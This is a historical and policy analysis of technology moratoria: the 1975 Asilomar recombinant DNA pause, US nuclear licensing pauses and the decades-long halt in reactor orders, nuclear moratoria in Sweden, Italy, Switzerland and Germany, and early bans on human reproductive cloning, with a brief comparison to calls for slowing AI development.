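The pause was temporary, whether we count it as lasting seven months or until 1982. Seven months is the best figure for the moratorium itself, because the scientists who proposed it had asked for a meeting to reconsider it, and that meeting ended it. The 1982 date is more useful for judging how long caution lasted, because until then scientists needed special permission to clone certain toxin genes.

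### Why the restrictions ended

The containment scheme best explains the decision at Asilomar to resume the research. It let work restart before scientists had settled how dangerous it was, and the letter had listed adequate methods of preventing spread as one way to end the pause. Biological containment was especially persuasive. In unscheduled workshops during the meeting, scientists began to design bacteria that they expected to reduce the risk by many orders of magnitude.

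There was too little new evidence to explain that decision. Berg and colleagues wrote in the summary statement that ignorance had compelled them to recommend considerable caution. Evidence mattered more after 1976, as infection specialists reviewed what they knew about K-12 and laboratories gained experience without a disaster. By 1982, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, laboratory research had proved generally safe.

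Scientists' control of the process also made the research easier to resume. The people who declared the pause wanted to do the experiments, and they chose who would attend the meeting that ended the pause. But this cannot fully explain the outcome, since the Cambridge board had no stake in the research and reached nearly the same conclusion. The board did depend on scientists for its information, and according to Cambridge Day, supporters of the research had the more polished case.

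The threat of legislation encouraged NIH to issue rules quickly in 1976, which allowed research to continue under a national standard. It had the opposite effect in 1977 and 1978, when the public fight over those rules kept NIH from relaxing them sooner, even though many scientists already considered them too strict.

Commercial interest grew throughout the period. Boyer helped to found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that engineered organisms could be patented. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, a study of the rise and fall of controls in the United States and Britain, Wright (2016) emphasises political power and attributes much of the change after 1978 to pressure for deregulation and fear of losing ground to foreign competitors. Her account fits the timing, but evidence of safety was growing in the same years, so timing alone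 cannot show which mattered more. Commerce is a weaker explanation for the 1975 decision, because the techniques had no practical application yet.

### Critics and the fiftieth anniversary

Critics have long argued that Asilomar treated a political question as a technical one. According to Yi, one participant later complained that the conference "did little or nothing about the broader issues" of big business in biotechnology. In 1976 Science for the People called for a national moratorium on combining genes from organisms that do not exchange them in nature. The moratorium was to last until the country had reassessed the risks, developed safer alternatives and created democratic procedures for deciding about the research.

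These demands help explain why narrowing the question made the pause easier to end. Scientists could agree on a type of air lock or a weakened bacterium, but people might have disagreed for decades about whether a procedure was democratic enough. Narrowing the question also left broader ones unanswered, and some came up again with later rules on altering human embryos. Critics are right that the meeting was too narrow to decide how society should use genetic engineering, but a wider agenda would not necessarily have produced better laboratory rules.

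In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian Luis Campos, who helped to organise the event, described three competing memories of the 1975 meeting. Some people remember it as a model of responsible self-government, others as a needless disruption of science, and others as an elitist meeting that shut out the public. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the 1975 meeting's real legacy was scientific self-regulation rather than any specific rule.

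The virologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that he doubted such a meeting could happen again. Very few people did this kind of work in 1975, he said, but the tools are now cheap and widespread. He also thought researchers should not be the only people with a say. The anniversary agenda was broader than the original, with sessions on biological weapons, AI and the use of engineered organisms outside the laboratory, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*.

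Journalists returned to the case in October 2026, when some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, presented the AI race as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. A day later, Here & Now's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) drew the same comparison. The biologists' problem was easier because their field was small and relied heavily on public money, and because the pause stopped only two types of experiment, so rival laboratories could keep competing on everything else.

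## The halt in US nuclear power construction

American utilities ordered two reactors in 1978 and then none for thirty years. Nobody declared this halt, and federal law never prohibited utilities from building more reactors. Federal regulators declared several pauses in licensing, but each ended within three years. Some states also passed moratoria on new plants, including California in 1976.

### The federal licensing pauses

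For most of this period, a reactor needed a federal construction permit and, later, a federal operating licence. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued both until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over.

The first pause followed a lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. A new law required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had planned to rely on other agencies' assessments. On 23 July 1971 an appeals court ruled that the AEC had to weigh the effects itself. The AEC did not appeal, and licensing stopped while its staff rewrote the rules and began the reviews. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history calls this an "involuntary licensing moratorium". The AEC's director of regulation hoped to limit the delays to six months by hiring 60 more people, but others expected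 delays of up to a year.

The AEC later reported a 17-month halt in major licensing decisions that ended in May 1972 (Davis 2019, *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5*). By that count, the halt began around the start of 1971. The court ruling came only ten months before the halt ended, so it cannot have caused all of it. Construction mostly continued, even at Calvert Cliffs, where the AEC judged that stopping would be very expensive and continuing would do little environmental harm (Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*). The pause did not discourage utilities, which ordered 38 reactors in 1972 and a record 42 in 1973, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

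A second pause began in August 1976, after the same court found that the government had not properly justified its estimates of the environmental effects of nuclear waste. The NRC stopped issuing construction permits and full-power operating licences until its staff produced a better analysis, which it expected by about 30 September. It thought an interim rule might allow licensing to resume as early as December (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Plans New Rulemaking Proceeding on Waste Management Impact for Reactor Licensing*, 1976). Utilities could still load fuel and run reactors at low power. The pause was short enough for the NRC to issue 15 construction permits in 1977.

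The third pause followed the worst accident in the history of US nuclear power. On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve and operator errors melted about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped licensing new plants while it investigated. A draft NRC policy would have withheld permits and full-power licences "pending further Commission direction", and set no end date. But the NRC resumed licensing for fuel loading and low-power tests in February 1980 and issued a full-power licence that August, 17 months after the accident. Over the next nine years it licensed more than 40 other reactors, under stricter rules on operator training and emergency planning. Germany's 2011 moratorium, by contrast, led to a phase-out.

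Construction permits took longer. In April 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) did not expect to finish any permit reviews before the end of fiscal year 1981. Early in 1982 it set out the requirements for the remaining applicants, but none of them obtained a permit. This is the best evidence that a licensing pause became permanent. However, utilities were also abandoning reactors that already had permits, such as the two at Marble Hill in Indiana, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists as cancelled in 1985.

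The most recent pause again concerned waste. In June 2012 the appeals court threw out the NRC's "waste confidence" rule, which rested on a finding that utilities could store spent fuel safely until a permanent repository opened. In August the NRC suspended final decisions on new reactors and licence extensions, while its staff continued the reviews. It adopted a replacement rule and lifted the suspension in August 2014. Two pairs of reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, had received their licences earlier in 2012, so work on them continued.

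| Start of pause | What had to happen first | Licensing resumed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1971 | New environmental reviews | May 1972 | 10 months, or 17 by the AEC's count |
| August 1976 | A better analysis of waste | By 1977 | Months |
| March 1979 | New safety requirements | February 1980 at low power, August 1980 at full power | 11 and 17 months |
| August 2012 | A new rule on spent fuel | August 2014 | 2 years |

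In all four cases, the agency that had stopped licensing could meet the condition for resuming through its own work. It was also under pressure to do so, because finished plants were standing idle or utilities were waiting to build. In 1976 the NRC counted two plants almost ready for operating licences and two more that would be ready within four months.

### California's condition and the other states

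California's 1976 moratorium on new nuclear plants sets a condition for ending it that the state cannot meet by itself. The state energy commission may not approve a new plant until it finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated means of disposing of high-level waste. Legislators passed the law as a milder alternative to a ballot initiative, which voters then rejected. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, ruling that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety but that a state could refuse new plants on economic grounds, including the risk that the lack of a way to dispose of waste would make them expensive.

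The federal government had already failed once to find a site for nuclear waste. In 1970 the AEC announced a repository in an abandoned salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, without thorough geological studies. The state geologist and other scientists objected, and the plan collapsed in 1972 when their concerns proved well founded, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history of nuclear regulation. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. It approved the site in 2002 over Nevada's objections, but the Obama administration abandoned the project and Congress stopped funding it. California's moratorium therefore depends on a federal decision that another state has strong reasons to resist.

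California's moratorium applies only to new plants. In 2022 the state's legislators voted to let its last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, run until 2030, five years longer than planned. The moratorium has more effect when a company wants to build a reactor, but for most of the time it has been in force it probably prevented little construction, because utilities were not ordering reactors in states without such laws either.

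More than a dozen states have restricted new nuclear plants at some point, several with a similar condition about waste. Wisconsin repealed its restrictions in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Connecticut made an exception in 2022 for the site of its existing plant. Illinois, which had imposed a moratorium in 1987, allowed reactors of up to 300 megawatts under a law signed in December 2023. In January 2026, its governor signed a bill to allow larger ones. In California, bills to exempt small reactors had not passed by the end of 2025.

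These moratoria proved reversible, but only when supporters of nuclear power won a legislative vote, which in Wisconsin took more than thirty years. None of these states changed its law because the federal government had met the exit condition by opening a repository for spent fuel.

### Orders, cancellations and capacity

The Energy Information Administration's yearly figures show that orders collapsed well before the accident at Three Mile Island.

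| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Full-power licences | Capacity at end of period (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1964 | 22 | 0 | 20 | 14 | 0.8 |
| 1965–1974 | 224 | 16 | 109 | 50 | 31.9 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 46 | 17 | 50.8 |
| 1979–1990 | 0 | 68 | 2 | 49 | 99.6 |
| 1991–2003 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 98.8 |

Reactor orders fell from 28 in 1974 to four in 1975, and utilities eventually cancelled all 41 reactors that they had ordered after 1973. Of the 124 cancellations, 53 (43 per cent) came before the end of 1978, so the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 cannot have caused them, though it may have hastened later ones.

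Nuclear power kept growing during the halt. Capacity doubled between 1979 and 1990 as utilities finished reactors ordered years before. Between 1990 and 2003, output rose by another third with almost no change in capacity, because plants spent less time out of service. They produced 66 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2003. The halt was only in starting new projects, and a moratorium on using nuclear power would have had very different effects.

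Thirty years passed between the last order of 1978 and the contract for two new reactors at Vogtle in 2008. The NRC authorised their construction in February 2012, 33 years after the last of the old permits. The gap in operating licences was shorter, almost twenty years, because the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, eventually completed Watts Bar 2, a reactor from the earlier boom. TVA received a construction permit for it in January 1973, suspended work several times and obtained an operating licence in October 2015 (Lochbaum (2015), in *NRC Issues Operating License for Watts Bar Unit 2*).

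The Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late. Together they added about 2.2 gigawatts of capacity and cost roughly $35 billion, against an early estimate of about $14 billion. The owners of two similar reactors at V.C. Summer had abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Both projects had federal permission to build, but other utilities did not order large reactors straight away after either one.

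### Why utilities stopped ordering

The first commercial prices for nuclear plants were misleadingly low. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to create a market. Westinghouse followed with similar offers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these contracts before they stopped offering them. Utilities that ordered later paid more of the true cost.

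Manufacturers also enlarged their designs before they had learned from the smaller ones. By the late 1960s they were selling reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when operating experience was limited to units of 200 megawatts or less. Before Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had approved construction of 38 larger units. Builders therefore made some of their later changes because they were still learning on full-sized plants.

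#### Regulation

The AEC's account partly supports the common view that regulation made reactors too expensive. Davis records that the AEC, in its review of 1973, put changes in regulatory procedures and licensing delays first among the reasons for rising costs. The AEC also blamed late equipment, inflation, a shortage of skilled workers and their falling productivity, and it noted that many of the same trends affected other power plants.

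The timing of the halt is hard to explain by slow licensing. The AEC said that in 1974 it had cut the time from accepting an application to issuing a construction permit to 19 months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Orders collapsed the next year. Rules that changed during construction are a more likely cause, since they could force builders to redo finished work.

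Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A Reactor-Level Analysis of Busbar Costs for US Nuclear Plants, 1970–2005*, compared 99 reactors and found wide differences in the cost of their electricity. Builders worked under the same federal rules, so regulation cannot be the whole explanation for their costs. In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that costs rose steeply in the United States but fell over time in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear power does not inevitably become more expensive as a country builds more of it. Koomey, Hultman and a colleague objected that the study included misleading early demonstration reactors and left out interest during construction.

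*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks the cost down further. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings, which keep radioactive material from escaping after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Still, some of the extra supervision probably existed to satisfy inspectors, so it is hard to separate the effects of regulation from those of poor management.

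#### Electricity demand

Slower growth in electricity demand is the explanation that best fits the fall in reactor orders. US electricity use grew by roughly 7 per cent a year during the 1960s. The Energy Information Administration's figures for nuclear output and nuclear power's share of total generation imply that US generation barely grew in 1974, after the oil embargo, and grew by about 3.5 per cent a year between 1973 and 1978.

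This difference mattered a great deal to a utility planning ten years ahead. If demand grows by 7 per cent a year, it doubles over the decade, and a company with ten plants needs ten more. At 3.5 per cent a year, demand rises by 41 per cent and the company needs only four more. If it has already ordered ten, it can cancel six even if regulation and public opinion stay the same. Forecasting errors were a particular problem for reactors because they took longer to build than coal or oil plants. The AEC's estimate for 1973 was about seven and a half years for a reactor and six for a coal or oil plant.

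#### Interest rates and delay

Interest made delay more expensive. If a utility spends a total of C in equal amounts at the end of each year for n years and borrows at interest rate r, the cost by the end of construction is

C × ((1 + r)^n − 1) / (r × n).

For $1 billion of construction spending, this gives the following totals:

| Construction time | At 6 per cent interest | At 12 per cent interest |
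|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.16 billion | $1.35 billion |
| 10 years | $1.32 billion | $1.75 billion |

A four-year delay adds about $160 million at the lower rate and $400 million at the higher one, even if the builders need no more concrete or labour. Giving regulation and interest rates separate shares of the blame is therefore misleading, because a new safety rule that delayed a plant in 1980 added far more to its cost than the same rule would have in 1965. The rate that US banks charged their best customers reached 12 per cent in 1974 and exceeded 20 per cent in late 1980. Borrowing costs may have contributed to the first wave of cancellations, but they better fit the second, which peaked at 18 cancellations in 1982.

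#### Project management

In 1973, TVA began building Watts Bar 1, the companion of the reactor it finished in 2015, at a projected cost of $370 million. When the NRC cleared Watts Bar 1 for low-power tests in 1995, it had cost $6.8 billion (Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Wins Low-Power License*). General inflation would have raised the original figure to only about $1.3 billion. TVA had considered the reactor complete in 1985 but withdrew its licence application after employees raised safety concerns. The NRC's refusal to license a plant with unresolved safety problems lengthened the project, but the problems began with TVA.

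#### Public opposition

Public opposition is a poor explanation for the collapse of reactor orders in 1975. In one survey, opponents of building more reactors first outnumbered supporters only after the Three Mile Island accident, and most people still did not want to close existing plants. In another poll, taken in May 1986 just after the Chernobyl disaster, 78 per cent of respondents opposed building more, but utilities had already ordered no reactors for eight years.

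Opponents had more influence through courts and local governments. The Calvert Cliffs lawsuit forced reviews of dozens of plants, and after 1979 a new rule on evacuation plans let states obstruct individual reactors. New York refused to take part in emergency planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The NRC could not compel the state to cooperate, but it still granted the plant a full-power licence in April 1989. The plant shut two months later and never restarted.

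Slower growth in electricity demand and rising costs best explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors in the mid-1970s. High interest rates, new safety requirements and troubled projects then turned the slump into a long halt. The Three Mile Island accident made recovery harder, but utilities would have had little reason to order reactors in the 1980s even without it, since many were still cancelling old orders.

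### Permits and construction since 2024

If weak demand helped to stop construction, stronger demand should help to restart it. Technology companies now want large amounts of steady power for data centres, and they have turned first to existing reactors. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a panel to oversee the restart and in May 2025 approved the plant's new name, the Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center. In July 2025 the commission cleared the Palisades reactor in Michigan, closed since 2022, to return to operating status. These restarts add capacity without a new construction permit or a new reactor.

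The federal government has tried to make licensing faster and cheaper. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 reduced fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the NRC to make its reviews more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030.

Construction permits came more slowly than the announcements. The NRC approved the Hermes test reactor in Tennessee in December 2023, before the ADVANCE Act, and two more small projects in autumn 2024, but none of the three was a full-sized commercial power plant. In March 2026 it authorised a construction permit for a full-sized commercial plant, the 345-megawatt reactor that TerraPower, a company co-founded by Bill Gates, is building at Kemmerer, Wyoming. TerraPower had applied in March 2024 and started non-nuclear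 construction there that June, so neither the act nor the executive orders prompted the project. They may have helped it through the NRC, which finished its safety review ahead of schedule.

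## Nuclear power moratoria in Sweden, Italy, Switzerland and Germany

American utilities decided themselves to stop ordering reactors, but in Sweden, Italy, Switzerland and Germany, voters and governments made the decision. They set several deadlines, but only the Swiss moratorium of 1990 ended on the promised date, with its backers asking for more time and failing to get it.

| Stop | Legal form | Stated term | What happened |
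|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1980 | Advisory referendum, then a decision of parliament | All reactors closed by 2010 | Ten of twelve were still running in 2010 |
| Italy, 1987 | Government decision after three referendums | Five years without new plants | All existing plants closed by 1990 |
| Switzerland, 1990 | Constitutional amendment | Ten years without new plants | Lapsed in 2000 |
| Germany, March 2011 | Safety orders to plant operators | Three months | A phase-out law followed that summer |
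| Italy, March 2011 | Government decree | One year | Voters rejected new plants within three months |
| Switzerland, 2018 | Ban in ordinary law | None | Voters decide on 28 February 2027 whether to lift it |

### Sweden

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led Sweden's parties to hold a referendum, which took place in March 1980. All three options on the ballot would eventually end nuclear power. Under options 1 and 2, Sweden would first complete a programme of twelve reactors and run them for their working lives, while under option 3 it would stop construction and close the six running reactors within ten years. Option 2, which also called for public ownership, won with 39.1 per cent of the vote, just ahead of option 3 with 38.7 per cent.

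Parliament chose 2010 after the vote, assuming that the last reactor would start in the mid-1980s and run for 25 years. The ballot had not mentioned 2010. The decision was therefore a ban with a long delay, and it first let the number of reactors double. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, parliament also prohibited permits for new reactors and made it illegal to draw up plans for one. The rule against drawing up plans lasted until 2006.

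In 1997 the government and two other parties dropped the 2010 deadline but agreed to close the two reactors at Barsebäck, a plant that Danish politicians disliked because it was about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen. The reactors shut in 1999 and 2005, and were the only ones that politicians closed directly. The owners of four others closed them between 2015 and 2020, citing low electricity prices, the cost of safety upgrades and a tax on nuclear capacity. In June 2010, the original deadline year, parliament voted 174–172 to let companies replace old reactors at existing sites.

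Nobody built a replacement under that law. The government that took office in October 2022 removed the limits on the number of reactors and on where companies could build them. In June 2026 it also decided to take a 60 per cent stake in a company that plans three small reactors near the Ringhals plant (World Nuclear News, *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft*, 2026). Calculations have put the cost at about €40 billion, and the European Commission may not approve the state aid until late 2027 (Demokraatti, *Ruotsi päätti tukea uutta ydinenergiahanketta*, 2026). The first reactor could be ready around 2035, fifty years after Sweden last started one (Xinhua, *瑞典时隔40多年再建反应堆 北欧核电迎复苏潮*, 2026).

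Investors also have to consider that politicians may change their minds again. An official inquiry has proposed compensating companies if a future government forces them to close their plants, according to the Swedish government offices' statement *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas* (2026). A past phase-out can make new construction more expensive even after the law has changed.

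The risk looks small for now. Both candidates for prime minister supported more nuclear power before the September 2026 election (B.T., *Svenske statsministerkandidater taler varmt om mere atomkraft*, 2026). On 29 November, four centre-right parties agreed to form a government and continue the expansion (Cunnane, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*, 2026). Two of them, the Centre Party and the Christian Democrats, had campaigned for option 3 in 1980.

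### Italy

Italians voted on three nuclear questions in November 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl. This type of Italian referendum can only repeal existing provisions, so they could not vote directly on closing the country's plants. The questions concerned a government committee's power to choose plant sites when local authorities would not, payments to towns that accepted plants, and the state electricity company's right to take part in nuclear projects abroad. Between 72 and 81 per cent of voters chose repeal on each question.

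The government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power in general. It halted new plants for five years and also closed the existing ones, which the moratorium did not require. The last two, Caorso and Trino Vercellese, shut in 1990. When the moratorium expired on schedule, companies had no nuclear projects to resume and no operating plants to build on.

Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to bring nuclear power back to Italy, passing a law for new plants in 2009. Opponents had already secured a referendum against it when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. Later that month the government approved a moratorium of at least one year. Berlusconi said openly in April that he wanted time for public opinion to calm down, because a vote held straight after the accident would rule out nuclear power for many years. Parliament then repealed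 the law's main provisions to try to make the referendum unnecessary, but the country's highest court of appeal let it go ahead. In June, 94 per cent of voters rejected new reactors, on a turnout of about 55 per cent.

This moratorium is unusual because supporters of nuclear power imposed it to protect their programme. Its failure is poor evidence that pauses become bans, since opponents had called the referendum before the pause began. A different length would have made no difference unless it had stopped the vote.

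Italy's parliament gave final approval to another return to nuclear power on 23 September 2026, when the Senate passed a bill by 81 votes to 51. The bill does not authorise any plants or choose any sites. It gives the government 12 months to write detailed rules, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). The government must also set up an independent nuclear safety authority and draw up a national programme, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). On the day of the vote, a group of French and Italian companies repeated their aim of having a first small reactor in Italy by 2035. If they succeed, Italy will have gone 45 years without nuclear generation after a five-year moratorium.

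### Switzerland

On 23 September 1990, Swiss voters rejected a proposal to phase out nuclear power, with 52.9 per cent against, but approved a ten-year ban on licensing new plants, with 54.5 per cent in favour. The ban passed by about 157,000 votes, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 23. September 1990* (1991).

Being temporary probably helped the moratorium pass. Its sponsors argued that it would allow a cautious change of direction without completely ruling out a return to nuclear power if electricity ran short, according to Swissvotes, a University of Bern database of Swiss referendums. The moratorium won about seven percentage points more support than the exit on the same day, so some voters evidently wanted a pause but not a permanent end.

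The Swiss prohibition expired automatically in September 2000. Campaigners proposed another ten-year moratorium in an initiative called MoratoriumPlus, which would also have limited how long old plants could run. In May 2003, 58.4 per cent of voters rejected it, and on the same day a larger majority rejected a separate proposal for a complete exit from nuclear power. By contrast, parliament has repeatedly extended a later moratorium on genetically modified crops.

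Whether the nuclear moratorium delayed anything is less clear. Switzerland's newest reactor had started in 1984, and parliament had abandoned the controversial Kaiseraugst project before the 1990 vote. Power companies did not apply to build new plants until 2008, eight years after the moratorium expired. The energy minister suspended all three applications on 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami in Japan, to review safety standards.

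That suspension is a better example of a pause becoming a ban than the ten-year moratorium. It had no fixed term, and just over ten weeks later, on 25 May, the government decided that Switzerland should not replace its reactors when they closed. In 2017, 58.2 per cent of voters approved an energy law that banned new plants from January 2018. Existing plants may run as long as the regulator considers them safe. One reactor closed in December 2019 and four remain (News.at, *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf*, 2026).

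Supporters of nuclear power responded with a popular initiative to allow every climate-friendly way of generating electricity. The government opposed changing the constitution and proposed removing the ban from the Nuclear Energy Act instead. Parliament agreed on 18 June 2026 after a close vote in the lower house. Opponents then collected more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). Switzerland will vote on 28 February 2027 (Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*).

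The Swiss debate over new reactors is mainly about winter electricity. Switzerland imported 6.8 terawatt-hours in the winter of 2025–26, about a fifth of the electricity it used. Solar panels supplied more than 2 terawatt-hours that winter, less than a third of the amount imported. Supporters of new reactors expect the shortfall to grow as old ones close. Opponents reply that reactors are expensive, leave radioactive waste and would take money from renewable energy. Neither side has a firm price for new plants, and the upper house asked the energy ministry to report on the financial consequences by the end of 2026.

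### Germany

Germany had already decided to give up nuclear power when its three-month moratorium began. In 2000 Gerhard Schröder's government of Social Democrats and Greens reached an agreement with the electricity companies, and this agreement became law in 2002. The law banned new plants and gave each existing reactor a fixed allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. Companies could transfer part of one reactor's allowance to another, so the law set no exact closing dates, but the last reactor would probably have shut around 2022.

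Angela Merkel's centre-right government weakened the law in 2010. It kept the ban on new plants but allowed older reactors enough extra output to run for eight more years and newer ones enough for fourteen. The amendment took effect that December, three months before the Fukushima accident.

On 14 March 2011 Merkel suspended the extension for three months. Federal and state authorities then had the seven oldest reactors taken off the grid for the same period while experts checked the safety of all 17. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service because of technical problems. The authorities relied on a clause in the nuclear law that let them stop a dangerous plant, and courts later ruled that the state of Hesse had used it unlawfully against the two reactors at Biblis.

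The orders expired in June, and the operators could in principle have restarted the reactors. They kept them shut because the government had already announced a new phase-out. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed the phase-out law on 30 June by 513 votes to 79. The law permanently closed the eight idle reactors and set fixed closing dates for the other nine.

| Policy in force | Probable or fixed date of the last closure |
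|---|---|
| Phase-out law of 2002 | Around 2022 |
| Extension of 2010 | Mid-2030s |
| Phase-out law of 2011 | 31 December 2022 |
| Amendment of November 2022 | 15 April 2023 |

Barnett cites the German moratorium as a temporary pause that became a permanent exit, but the dates suggest that the moratorium mostly returned the country to its earlier policy. The last reactors closed within about a year of the original schedule, and new plants had been banned since 2002. Some of the reactors shut down in March 2011 had nearly used up their original allowances and would have closed soon without the extension.

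Barnett's reading still has some merit. The extension was law in March 2011, and without the Fukushima accident the government would probably have kept it for at least the rest of its term. The new law was also firmer than the old one, because it set dates that companies could not postpone by running a reactor less and the conservatives now supported it. But the accident explains these changes better than the pause does. The Greens won the state of Baden-Württemberg two weeks after the moratorium began, which frightened Merkel's party. A government under that pressure could have passed the same law without declaring a pause, and the Swiss government announced its own exit before the German moratorium expired.

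Germany's moratorium probably made the exit from nuclear power easier. It shut down seven reactors before parliament had debated their future, so the companies would have had to restart them despite public opposition. A count of pauses should include Germany among those followed by a ban, but note that the country had already decided on a ban before the pause.

Germany is now dismantling its last three reactors, which received their dismantling permits between April 2023 and September 2024 (the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zum Stand des AKW-Rückbaus* (2026)). A group of former plant managers and nuclear experts nevertheless told the government in June 2026 that restarting German reactors was technically feasible and sensible (World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026)). That claim becomes harder to defend as workers remove more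 components. New plants are not a quick alternative because they remain illegal and experts in the economy ministry reportedly doubt that small reactors are ready for the market (ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026)).

### Why some stops were easier to reverse

Sweden and Switzerland stopped new construction but kept most of their reactors running, so they still have trained staff, experienced regulators and sites where people are used to a nuclear plant. Sweden plans to build its new reactors beside old ones. Italy closed all its reactors and must now recreate a regulator before it can consider an application. The US Congress avoided a similar loss during the country's pause in nuclear tests by paying to keep the Nevada site ready to resume them.

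Whether ending a moratorium required a vote mattered less than one might expect. The Swiss moratorium of 1990, the Italian one of 1987 and the German safety orders of 2011 all expired without a vote to end them, but none of these expiries led promptly to new construction or a restart. Companies regained a legal right but had no immediate wish, or no political support, to use it. Swiss voters refused an extension in 2003, so they would have ended the moratorium even if the law had required a vote. The need for a vote may matter more in February 2027, because the ban stays in force if Swiss voters reject parliament's amendment.

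Accidents changed policy quickly. Italy held a referendum within two years of Chernobyl, and Germany and Switzerland suspended their nuclear plans within days of Fukushima. The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 moved policy back towards nuclear power. Zampano (2026) reported in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* that Italy's government cites the invasion in its case for nuclear power. Economiesuisse, the Swiss business federation, argues that the crisis undermined the case for the ban. But the crisis cannot explain every reversal, because Sweden legalised replacement reactors in 2010 and Italy tried to return to nuclear power before Fukushima.

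The loss of Russian gas affected Germany more severely than the other three countries. Germany had three working reactors when the crisis began. They were due to close at the end of 2022, and their operators had planned fuel and staffing for that date. The government let the reactors run for another three and a half months on their existing fuel.

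## Human reproductive cloning since 1997

Unlike the European nuclear phase-outs, which closed working power plants, laws against cloning people forbid something that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has done. California, Israel and Russia each began with a five-year ban. California made its ban permanent, Israel has renewed its ban five times, and Russia let its ban lapse for almost three years before restoring it without an end date.

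### How cloning works

To clone an animal, scientists remove the nucleus, which holds almost all the DNA, from an unfertilised egg. They fuse the egg with a body cell from the animal they want to copy. If this works, the egg resets the body cell's genes to the state of those in a new embryo and begins to divide. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised President Clinton, called the technique somatic cell nuclear transfer. The clone resembles a later-born identical twin, except that a little of its DNA comes from the egg.

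In reproductive cloning, a doctor would transfer the cloned embryo to a woman's uterus to produce a child. In research cloning, also known as therapeutic cloning, scientists grow the embryo for about five days and remove its stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. This destroys the embryo, which some people regard as killing a human being. Both begin with the same laboratory procedure, so legislators found it hard to ban one without taking a position on the other.

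In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult's udder cell. They had fused 277 eggs with udder cells and transferred the 29 embryos that developed to surrogate ewes, which produced a single lamb. At that rate, cloning one child would take hundreds of donated eggs and many failed transfers, and nobody could predict the child's health.

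### The proposed US ban and the deadlock in Congress

Within days of the announcement, Clinton stopped federal funding for attempts to clone people and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to report. In June 1997 its *Recommendations of the Commission* called any attempt to clone a child morally unacceptable "at this time", because the technique was unsafe. The commission asked private clinics and companies to refrain voluntarily from such attempts. It also asked Congress for a ban that would expire after three to five years, with a report on the science and ethics before then. It left open whether the country should eventually allow cloning or ban it permanently.

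Clinton proposed a five-year ban. A paper in the files of the White House's Domestic Policy Council counted the time limit as a strength, noting that public views of heart transplants and test-tube babies had changed. But the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies and was then called RAFI, said that "a five year ban is no ban at all" and predicted that commercial cloning would begin around the time the ban ended. Congress never passed the ban, but commercial human cloning still did not begin.

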